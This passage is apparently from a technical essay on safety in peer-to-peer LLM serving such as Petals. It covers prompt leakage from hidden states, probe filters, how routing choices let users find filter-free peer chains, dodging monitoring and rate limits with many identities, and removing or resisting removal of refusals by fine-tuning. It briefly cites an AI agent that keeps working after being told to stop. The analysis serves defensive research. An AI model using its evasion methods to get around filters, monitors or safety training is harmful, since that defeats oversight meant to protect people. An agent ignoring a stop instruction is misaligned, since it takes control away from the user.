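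Early layers leaked the most. In one test, the prompts contained personal details such as names and dates, and the attacker had trained only on Wikipedia text. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model, the attacker recovered 97% of the tokens from the hidden states entering the second layer, 84% in the middle of the model and 81% after the last layer. With Meta's Llama 3.2, the figures were 92%, 89% and 81%. In the hardest setting, recovery fell much more steeply from early to late layers, and late layers leaked little. But for the models tested, a well-prepared peer could read most of a prompt from anywhere in the chain. These results may not hold for a model as large as BLOOM, which has 46 times as many parameters as Phi-3.5.

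Pictures can leak as well. In *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested four families of newer models that accept images, including Llama 4 Scout. They could rebuild a user's picture in detail from the early layers, and could still produce an image with the same general content from later ones.

The answer is exposed in the same way as the prompt, because the embedding of each new token also goes down the chain. A peer that can recover the prompt's tokens can therefore read the answer, one token behind the user.

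### Filtering without the text

The leak that harms privacy would also let an honest peer filter text. The peer could rebuild the text and run an ordinary guard on it. It could also apply a probe directly to the hidden states, which takes less compute and is less intrusive because the result is a score instead of a readable prompt.

Such a probe would be tiny. If 22 peers share BLOOM's 70 layers, each holds three or four. A linear probe on three layers has about 43,000 weights, and running it takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation the peer already does for each token.

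The probe's accuracy is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues found that linear probes got worse as they used fewer layers. With all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, their probe let through about 1.4% of a fixed collection of jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues needed only one layer, but they chose it from the middle of the model, used more complex probes, and looked for hacking instead of weapons. These results suggest that a peer in the middle of the chain might filter fairly well, but they provide little evidence about peers at either end. Peers with the first layers can most easily rebuild the text, but their hidden states may not yet contain much about what it means.

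Anthropic and Google tested their probes on models they run themselves. Luo and colleagues tested whether peers could read prompts, but didn't try to block any prompts. None of these experiments put a guard on a volunteer's machine, so the case for filtering on hidden states in a swarm depends on combining results from different models and settings.

A real test would have to account for some features of Petals that company systems lack. Petals compresses hidden states to half their size before sending them. Borzunov and colleagues saw no noticeable effect on the model's answers, but a probe trained on uncompressed states might give different results. Users' add-ons, such as soft prompts and adapters, also change the hidden states, sometimes for good reasons.

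They also give an attacker more ways to fool a probe. Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because a user can't easily control a model's internal states, but Claude's users can send only ordinary input such as text. A Petals client sends the first peer a list of numbers that need not correspond to any real words, and can alter the numbers again at later points in the chain. An attacker who also has the probe's weights may be able to search for inputs that keep the probe's score low and still produce the forbidden answer.

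False alarms would add up along the chain. If 30% of peers filter, a chain of 22 peers contains six or seven filters on average. If each filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop about 6% of harmless requests. They would stop fewer if they used similar probes, which would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Who chooses the chain

Even a perfect filter works only on requests that pass through it, so much depends on who chooses the peers. In an example with invented numbers, a network splits its model into 22 stages, each served by r interchangeable peers. Each peer independently filters with probability 0.3, and a filter catches every forbidden request.

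Filters on 30% of peers would be enough to protect almost the whole network. If the network assigns a random peer to each of the 22 stages in a chain, the chance that none of them has a filter is 0.7^22, or about 0.04%.

In Petals, the client chooses. A malicious user then needs just one unfiltered peer at each stage. All r peers at a stage filter with probability 0.3^r, so a filter-free chain exists with probability

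(1 − 0.3^r)^22.

| Peers per stage (r) | Peers in the network | Chance that a filter-free chain exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 44 | 13% |
| 3 | 66 | 55% |
| 5 | 110 | 95% |
| 10 | 220 | 99.99% |

Although the same share of peers filter in every row, the filters go from nearly always working to nearly never working as the network grows. Extra peers make a swarm fast and reliable, but they also give a malicious user more ways to avoid the filters.

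Recruiting more peers willing to filter helps little compared with controlling routing. With five peers per stage, about two thirds of peers would have to filter to keep the chance that a filter-free chain exists below 5%. If the network assigned peers at random, 13% would be enough to put a filter in 95% of chains.

A user can easily find a chain of peers without filters, because a peer with a filter exposes it by refusing. The Petals client would automatically replace the peer that refused, so the user wouldn't have to edit the software. In the example with five peers per stage, the client would get about nine refusals on average across all the stages, and it could save a list of the unfiltered peers for next time. A peer could hide its filter by returning wrong numbers instead of refusing, but then nobody could tell it apart from a dishonest peer.

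Random assignment fails in the same way if the network treats a refusal as a breakdown and replaces only the peer that refused. The user again gets through after about nine refusals. To prevent this, a refusal has to end the whole request. The user can then start over with a new random chain, but only about one in 2,600 chains has no filters.

The assignment also has to be binding. Someone with an edited client could ignore it and contact peers of their choice directly, unless those peers reject requests that the network didn't assign to them. A peer's owner who doesn't care to filter might still follow this rule if the network paid only for assigned work. But assigning peers and controlling payment would restore part of the operator's role.

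Real filters also miss some forbidden requests. If each filter caught half of them and the filters' mistakes were unrelated, random chains would still stop 97%. If every filtering peer ran the same guard, all would miss the same requests, and the network would stop only about half. Different guards would therefore protect better than one standard guard, though they would also produce more false alarms.

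The same arithmetic applies to peers that spy on users. Suppose 30% of peers recorded prompts instead of filtering them. With 22 peers in each chain, 99.96% of chains would include at least one peer that records prompts. Letting clients choose the peers lets malicious users avoid the filters, but it doesn't help honest users avoid the spies, because a peer that copies hidden states still returns correct results and gives no sign of the copying.

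## Abuse monitoring, rate limits and bans

A filter checks one exchange at a time, so it can miss an attack in which each step looks harmless. To catch such attacks, an operator records what each account does and can then slow the account down or close it, but no one in a peer-to-peer network has the whole record.

### Misuse that shows only across requests

Security staff ask about software weaknesses and remote access in their ordinary work, but together such questions may mean that someone is preparing an attack. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

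Some invented numbers show how much a record helps. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and certain questions are five times as common among attackers as among other users. After n such questions, the odds that the user is an attacker are about

5^n / 10,000,

provided each question is a separate clue. One question gives odds of about 1 to 2,000, which hardly justifies reading someone's conversations. Six questions give odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 61% chance.

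Repeated prompts can also be a sign of abuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 will succeed. A single blocked prompt may be a false alarm, but 200 near-copies from one account are very unlikely to be. Anthropic says that espionage by governments and extortion with stolen data also show up only across many requests.

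Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attackers used login details stolen from business customers. Their requests arrive under a trusted company's name, so Anthropic has to notice that the account is behaving unusually. AI agents can also misbehave without any attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps working after the user has told it to stop, which nobody could recognize without seeing the earlier instruction.

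### What operators keep, and who may read it

OpenAI's developer documentation says that the company normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat for breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

Some business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and began requiring 30 days of retention on every platform that offered these models, including other companies' clouds. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and Mythos is open only to approved partners.

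By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when an automated system flags something. Each access goes into a log that they cannot edit. Customers who refuse retention cannot use the models. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, listed Fable 5 as unavailable to accounts that had not agreed to share data with the model's provider.

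*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that many companies declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, did not run its verified tests because it would have had to expose the questions. Anthropic had expected objections but wrote in an August risk report that the rule was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

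Anthropic then developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with advice from more than 100 customers. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Banks and hospitals often have staff cleared to read such material, and may be legally unable to show it to anyone else.

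Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from fall 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organizations can use Fable 5 and its successors without retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's filters still check their traffic, and the company can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. Either the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges. When it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal by showing OpenAI the relevant content. The one exception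 is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because US law requires it to report such material.

| System | Where the content stays | Who gets the warning | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer | The customer's staff |
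| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer in full; OpenAI gets a category and severity | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

OpenAI's policy differs less from Anthropic's in practice than The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* suggested when it presented the two as opposites. OpenAI also keeps logs for 30 days unless it has approved a customer for an exemption and, according to its documentation, can withdraw that exemption for particular models. After withdrawing it, OpenAI can keep flagged content and have staff read it if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm.

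DeepLearning.AI's article also points out that hiding data from a company's employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems. The monitoring software has to decrypt the conversations to read them, wherever they are. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the exact criteria for a warning. OpenAI's documentation now cites a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI had promised for September.

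### Monitoring when no one is in charge

Parts of Private Safety Processing would work in a peer-to-peer network. The client could store the user's conversations, and an open-weight model on the same computer could review them and assign a category and severity. But the client would have nobody to send the result to. OpenAI can act on a warning because it runs the model and can stop serving the customer. It also requires the customer to store conversations as a condition of service, whereas someone running their own Petals client could delete the log or never create one.

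Abuse monitoring and bans suit a business that runs a client for its own visitors. The business can keep 30 days of conversations, review them automatically and close a visitor's account, much as Anthropic's corporate customers do with their staff. This protects against stolen accounts and visitors who know no other way to reach the model, but not against someone who installs their own client.

Serving peers could do the monitoring instead, but each would see only part of a user's activity. If an attacker sends the six questions from the earlier example to six different peers, the one question each peer sees suggests only a 1 in 2,000 chance that the user is an attacker. Best-of-N jailbreaking would be just as hard to spot, because 200 variations of a prompt spread over 200 peers would look unrelated. In Petals, honest users would often return to the same fast peers and build up a history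 there. A malicious user could avoid building up a history by changing peers, though responses would be somewhat slower.

Peers could pool their warnings without sharing prompts. If each of the six published a label such as "possible cyberattack, low severity" next to the user's identity, any of them could combine the labels and reach the 61% estimate. But a malicious peer could publish false labels about an innocent user. The network could require users to sign their requests and peers to show the user's signature with each label. A signature proves that the user sent something, but somebody has to read the prompt to check whether the label is fair. The accused user would have to choose between accepting the label and showing a private conversation to strangers.

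Appeals are difficult even with a company in charge. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists them among the challenges of privacy-preserving safeguards, along with incidents, software updates and whom each party has to trust. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure. OpenAI can at least decide an appeal and repair its own software, while a network of independent peers would first have to agree on who may do either.

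### Counting requests across peers

A rate limit looks better suited to a peer-to-peer network than monitoring does because it works without anyone reading the requests, but it still depends on peers sharing a count of each user's requests. If 200 peers each run the whole model and allow a user 50 requests a day without comparing counts, the user can make 10,000 requests a day.

Splitting the model by layers reduces the problem. Suppose 110 peers share a model in 22 stages, with five peers at each stage. Every answer needs one peer from each stage, so a daily limit of 50 answers per peer allows 5 × 50 = 250 answers a day, compared with 110 × 50 = 5,500 if each peer could answer alone. The total depends on the stage with the fewest peers. As with filters, adding peers to make the network faster also weakens the limit.

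The peers could instead keep a shared tally, perhaps in the same kind of distributed directory that Petals uses to list its layers. Updates take time to spread, so a user with a limit of 50 requests could send one to each of 200 peers at once, and every peer would see an unused allowance. To prevent this, peers would have to agree on the count before they start work, which adds a delay once per request rather than once per token.

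Even a perfect tally counts identities, not people. A user with 200 identities and 50 requests for each is back to 10,000 a day.

### Making identities scarce

In most peer-to-peer software, an identity is just a cryptographic key, and a computer can create thousands of keys in a second, so one person can easily create any number of fake, or "sybil", identities. To limit people, a network has to tie each identity to something they can't easily get more of.

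Payment is the simplest choice. If every request costs money, a user pays the same for a given number of requests whether they use one identity or 200, so splitting requests among identities brings no advantage. But payment limits only people who are short of money, and it would have excluded some of the users Petals was built for.

A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest users, who get it back when they leave. Two hundred identities with a $20 deposit each would tie up $4,000. That may stop a casual abuser, but at an interest rate of 5% it costs a determined one only $200 a year. The deposit deters more if users can lose it for misconduct, but that requires proof the whole network accepts.

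Verifying identity comes closest to limiting each person to one account. A verifier checks a passport or phone number and refuses to register the same person twice. The network has to trust the verifier, and users have to trust it not to link their names to their prompts. People can also sell or steal verified accounts, as the thefts from Anthropic's customers show.

Anonymous tokens remove the link between names and prompts. The best-known system is Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardized in 2024. An issuer gives a user tokens after checking something such as a passport or payment, and the user later spends them elsewhere. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognize them when the user spends them.

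One version uses a blind RSA signature. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All calculations use remainders after division by N, and the numbers are chosen so that raising something to the power d and then e gives back the original. The user picks a random token, computes its hash h (a fixed-length fingerprint), and hides h by multiplying it by a random number r raised to the power e:

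blinded value = h · r^e

issuer's reply = (h · r^e)^d = h^d · r

The user divides the reply by r to get h^d, the issuer's signature on a token it never saw. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and comparing the result with h. With the toy numbers N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a user who has h = 5 and picks r = 2 computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The user halves it to get 14. The signature is valid because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, which is h. Real systems use values of N that are hundreds of digits long.

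An issuer could give each verified person 50 tokens a day that any serving peer could check without contacting the issuer. But a token is just a number, so a user can copy it and use it at 200 peers at once. Peers can prevent this only by comparing lists of used tokens before serving each request, which brings back the problem of the common tally.

### A quota that exposes whoever breaks it

A rate-limiting nullifier lets peers identify a peer who cheated after the fact. Developers in the Ethereum cryptocurrency community designed it to stop spam in anonymous messaging. Members stay anonymous while they keep to their quota, but anyone who exceeds it reveals the secret that protects their deposit.

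To join, a member picks a large random secret, a0, adds its hash to a public membership list and pays a deposit. Take a quota of one request per period. In each period, the member's software computes a new number, a1, by hashing a0 together with the period's date. The two numbers define a straight line:

y = a0 + a1·x

For each request, the software hashes the prompt and the serving peer's name to get x, then calculates y. It sends the peer the point (x, y) and a tag called the nullifier, which is a hash of a1 and is the same for all the member's requests in that period. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that a0 belongs to someone on the membership list and that the software calculated a1, y and the tag correctly. The proof reveals nothing else.

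One point doesn't determine a line, because a line can pass through it at any slope. With two points, anyone can calculate the slope and then the secret:

a1 = (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1)

a0 = y1 − a1·x1

Suppose a0 = 7 and a1 = 3. A request with x = 2 gives y = 7 + 3 × 2 = 13. A second request from the same member in the same period, with x = 5, gives y = 7 + 3 × 5 = 22. Two peers that compare tags will notice the match and combine the points. The slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and the secret is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. With the secret, they can claim the deposit and have the member removed from the list.

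In this example, if a0 and a1 are positive whole numbers, even the single point (2, 13) reveals that a0 is odd and less than 13. Real schemes avoid this by calculating in a finite field, where numbers wrap around after a very large prime, as hours do on a clock. Every possible value of a0 then fits a single point equally well. The new slope in each period stops anyone from combining points from different days.

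x has to depend on the peer's name as well as the prompt. If it depended only on the prompt, a member could send the same prompt to 200 peers and reveal the same point each time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the member would get up to 200 different answers without exposing the secret.

A quota of 50 requests a day needs only a small change. The software numbers the day's requests from 1 to 50, includes the number when it computes a1, and proves that the number is in that range without revealing it. Each request then has its own line and tag, so peers can't tell that two requests come from the same member. If the member uses a number twice, two points on the same line become public.

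A network could sell AI requests in the same way. A $20 deposit at one cent per request would give the member tickets numbered 1 to 2,000 with no daily limit, and using a ticket twice would expose the secret. The member could pay for thousands of answers without letting the peers link them to each other. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the network would have to charge for the longest answer it allows or refund the difference.

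The main advantage over a common tally is that peers don't have to agree before they serve a request. They can compare tags an hour or a day later and still punish a cheat. But the deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating during that delay. If peers compare tags once a day, a member could use all 50 numbers at all 200 peers before anyone noticed. The member would lose the $20 deposit and get 10,000 requests, at a fifth of a cent each. Members could also report themselves under another name to recover the deposit, so the network has to destroy part of it instead of paying all of it to whoever finds the two points.

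### What a quota can and can't stop

Rate limits can therefore work without an operator, as long as peers demand the proofs and publish the tags. Volunteers have a good reason to do both, since extra requests use their electricity for nothing, but a peer that is paid for every request has an incentive to let the extra ones through. Suppose it earns one cent per request and could collect a $20 deposit by reporting a member who exceeds the quota. If that member sends it 100 extra requests a day, the peer earns an extra $1 a day, so after 20 days it makes more by not reporting the member.

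The network can weaken this incentive by paying only for requests that come with a valid, unused number. But the user can still pay the peer directly, and no one else will see the transaction. As with filters, a user who wants to escape the quota needs one willing peer that holds the whole model, or a willing peer at every stage of a split model.

A quota that everyone enforces still limits only the number of requests, so a person with 50 requests a day can ask 50 dangerous questions. Trying 200 variations of a forbidden prompt would take four days instead of a few minutes. The limit is a bigger obstacle for AI agents, which may call the model for every step of a task. An agent that needs 2,000 requests would take 40 days. Honest users' agents would be just as slow, so a network would be under pressure to raise the quota or sell exemptions.

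Anonymous quotas also make monitoring harder because they prevent peers from linking a member's requests, which a peer must do to notice the six suspicious questions. A compromise is to add a tag that stays the same for a month, such as a hash of a0 and the month's name, with a proof that the tag is correct. Peers could then combine warnings about the same anonymous member for up to a month, similar to Anthropic's 30-day window. Dishonest peers could also use the tag to collect a month of someone's prompts. Prompts often contain names and other personal details, so the member might not stay anonymous for long.

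### What a ban means

A ban by OpenAI can cover all of a person's accounts, but in a network where identities are free, a banned user can create another key and continue. If a new identity costs money, bans make misuse more expensive. For example, if an identity costs $5, in fees or a lost deposit, and its owner can make 100 harmful requests before peers block it, bans add five cents to the cost of each request. The network can raise that cost by detecting misuse sooner or by charging more for identities, though higher charges also burden honest newcomers.

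With a rate-limiting nullifier, peers can remove a member whose secret has become public, but this happens only to members who exceed the quota. A member who sends one forbidden prompt a day is not exposed, because they never reveal a second point on any line.

To ban an anonymous member for what they wrote, a network has to block them without identifying them. One method is for members to attach two values to every request: a random number r, and a hash of the member's secret a0 together with r. If peers decide that a request broke the rules, they add both values to a public blocklist. Each member then has to prove, without revealing a0, that their secret doesn't produce any of the listed hashes. The banned member can't do this, and nobody learns who it is. In this simple form, the work grows with the list, so after 10,000 bans every request needs a proof covering about 10,000 entries.

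The cryptography only enforces the blocklist, and somebody has to decide what goes on it. If any peer can add an entry, a malicious one can ban innocent users. If the peers vote, one person can set up hundreds of peers and win. Votes would have to depend on something scarce, such as deposits or completed work, which would give the most power to whoever owns the most hardware. Small groups whose members know one another, such as Buzz communities, avoid this problem.

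Operators can also restrict users without banning them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Someone flagged by mistake can still use the model for most things. A developer could train an open-weight model to do the same, but each peer would have to know which users to restrict. Flagged users would have an incentive to return under new identities, so peers would have to restrict every new user until that user has built up a good record. Users who avoid any lasting identity for privacy reasons would never get the full model.

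## Safeguards trained into the weights

A network has to recognize a flagged user before it can restrict them. A developer can avoid this problem by training the model to refuse certain requests no matter who sends them. The developer does this training once, before release, and every peer that downloads the weights gets the safeguard too. Peers don't have to install a filter, compare lists or give up income.

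Moderation, monitoring and access controls stop applying once anyone can download a model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that this leaves the weights as one of the few places for a safeguard. A safeguard in the weights works the same way when the model is split between machines. A peer in Petals holds only a few layers, but the whole chain computes the same answer as the developer's model, as long as each peer runs the right weights.

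Developers can build safeguards into the weights either by training the model to refuse requests it could answer or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model so that it has little to reveal.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it practices predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. For each token, the training software calculates a loss,

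loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss. Pretraining treats all text alike, so the model learns dangerous facts in the same way as harmless ones.

Models learn to refuse after pretraining, usually through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, which for dangerous prompts are refusals. If training raises the probability of a refusal's opening token from 0.02 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls from 3.9 to 0.1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the original model more likely to give answers of that kind.

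Safeguards trained into the weights protect honest users well, because these users don't try to get around them. The safeguards work on a volunteer's graphics card just as they do in a data center, even if neither the user nor the volunteer has thought about safety. They are weaker against a malicious user who can only send prompts, because many jailbreaks get past them when no guard is running.

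Anyone who can alter the weights can cheaply remove the model's refusals and keep its other abilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI confirmed this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), where they brought gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero. In whole-model serving, the owner of a single peer can therefore offer strangers a model that refuses almost nothing.

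Refusals are easy to remove because safety training changes little of what the model knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes this training as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can make a model less safe, and peer networks compress models to fit them on small graphics cards. Borzunov and colleagues did not measure refusals in their tests of compressed BLOOM. Anyone who compresses a model for a peer network should therefore retest its refusals instead of relying on the developer's results.

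### Training an add-on through other people's machines

Training a very large model to behave differently usually requires hardware that can hold it. In Petals, other people's machines hold the model and compute the gradients used to train a user's adapter or soft prompt. The peers' weights don't change, so owners who inspect their machines will find the developer's model with its safeguards intact. But the adapter or soft prompt, trained mostly with honest peers' computing power, can change how the whole model behaves, including what it refuses.

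Companies that let customers train their models can check the training data or repair the finished model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that these defenses assume central control over training. A Petals peer could try to judge training examples from their hidden states, as it might judge prompts. But Hossain and colleagues also note that training on harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a peer could approve every example and still help undo the safeguard.

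A simpler rule would be to decline all gradient requests. A peer can recognize them without reading anything, because the data runs backward through its layers. The rule could also be the software's default setting, which most volunteers would probably never change. Suppose 90% of peers keep it in a network with 22 stages. With ten peers per stage, the chance that a client can find a willing peer at every stage is

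(1 − 0.9^10)^22 ≈ 0.008%.

With 50 peers per stage, the figure is 89%. A default therefore works far better than filters that only a minority of owners install, but it would still fail in a large enough network.

Without gradients, legitimate users would lose one of the main uses Petals was built for. Borzunov and colleagues designed it for researchers who adapt models as well as for people who chat with them, and they report that training small add-ons often works about as well as retraining the whole model. A researcher could still train a classifier on the last layer's hidden states, for example to sort product reviews into good and bad, but could no longer use the swarm to train soft prompts at the model's input or adapters between its layers. Training those elsewhere would again require a machine that can hold or offload the full model.

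The rule would do little to stop a determined person. The swarm processed 179 tokens per second in the test with 14 real servers, using the large batches that suit training. Borzunov and colleagues calculated that offloading on a single A100 data-center card could reach 170. These figures cover only the forward pass, but they suggest that one rented card could replace the swarm for training. Once someone has trained an add-on, they can publish it, and other Petals users can run it without sending any gradient requests.

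Refusing to compute gradients would therefore mostly affect people who can't afford to rent hardware, including students and casual abusers. A network could reduce the harm to students by accepting training jobs only from members it can hold to a quota. The quota would do little to protect refusals, since so little training is enough to remove them, but it could matter more for safeguards that take longer to undo.

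### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper resistance is how much work it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. Researchers usually measure it in training steps or tokens. In each step, the software processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

One approach, unlearning, tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model on text about the forbidden subject until its hidden states for that text point in a random direction. It also keeps the hidden states for other text close to what they were.

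Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, went further by simulating the attacker during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that has already unlearned a subject. It then looks for weights θ that minimize

λ₁ · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attacker has retrained it. L_TR is low if the retrained model is still bad at the forbidden subject, so the first term favors weights that remain safe after an attack. L_retain, which keeps the model useful, is the ordinary loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's hidden states and its original ones. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1.

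The choice of L_TR was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell again. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, which meant spreading the retrained model's probability evenly over many tokens. The full training had 750 rounds, with simulated attacks of 64 steps each.

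TAR was tested on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not dangerous themselves. The scores after retraining are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, after retraining | TAR, after retraining | General accuracy lost with TAR |
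|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

TAR kept the scores fairly close to guessing, while RMU's protection almost disappeared. But the TAR model lost a good deal of its general knowledge. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, 63.9% of jailbreaks worked on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on ordinary Llama 3. TAR's resistance also varied when the attacker trained only a small add-on, which is the kind of training Petals offers.

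The results did not hold up well when others repeated the tests. Qi and colleagues examined a later version of TAR, said to withstand 5,000 steps, and another method called RepNoise. Using the models the original researchers released and only the types of attack they had considered, Qi and colleagues found that just changing the random order of the training examples could make either defense fail. The original RepNoise tests always used the same order, so they could not have revealed this.

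Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims and compare them to the ratings of household safes. A "TL-15" rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. Claims about a safeguard in the weights similarly need to specify which attacks it withstands and for how long, since an attacker can keep a copy of the model and try for as long as they like.

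According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of training, though developers often report thousands or tens of thousands. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defenses such as TAR, and searched for the most effective settings. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

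These defenses may also have a theoretical limit. Many try to make a model slow to learn from further training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that for a broad class of these methods, including their own, an attacker who knows enough can restore fast learning with only a linear increase in the model's size. They conclude that lasting protection will need methods that do something other than slow down training.

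### Leaving knowledge out

Unlearning tries to hide or scramble what the model already knows about a subject. A developer can instead remove that subject from the training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not the specialized biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. As in the tests of TAR, they used harmless expert questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

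Their filter had two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects, and software approved every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the total. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

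The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The filtered models did no better than chance on weapons-related questions without multiple-choice options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

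The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, sometimes changing all the weights and sometimes training only an adapter. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the longest attack in the study. That is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood.

When O'Brien and colleagues further trained language models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models originally trained on filtered data showed no more knowledge of the filtered subject than before. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's hidden states on a forbidden subject. This matters in a network like Petals, where many people train add-ons for innocent reasons. Their work could weaken a safeguard added after training, but it is unlikely to supply facts that were filtered out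 of the model's training data.

Developers of AI models for biology already rely on data filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

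### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at about $200, and Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

These costs are also falling. The forum post estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 1.4 a year if only hardware improves, and by 4.2 if training methods improve as well. At the faster rate, a safeguard would have to cost about $700,000 to undo today to still cost $10,000 to undo three years from now.

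Attackers may find suitable training data harder to get than computing power. The attack used data from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and test questions. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect, but they don't know how much of it an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

A peer network could make such retraining harder for a user who depends on honest peers, but not for someone who rents two graphics cards for a day. If the network counted every 2,048 tokens of training text as one request and allowed 50 requests a day, sending 305 million tokens through the swarm would take more than eight years. The attacker would also have to show the peers a large collection of text on a single dangerous subject, which is more conspicuous than one question.

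### Better filters and active suppression

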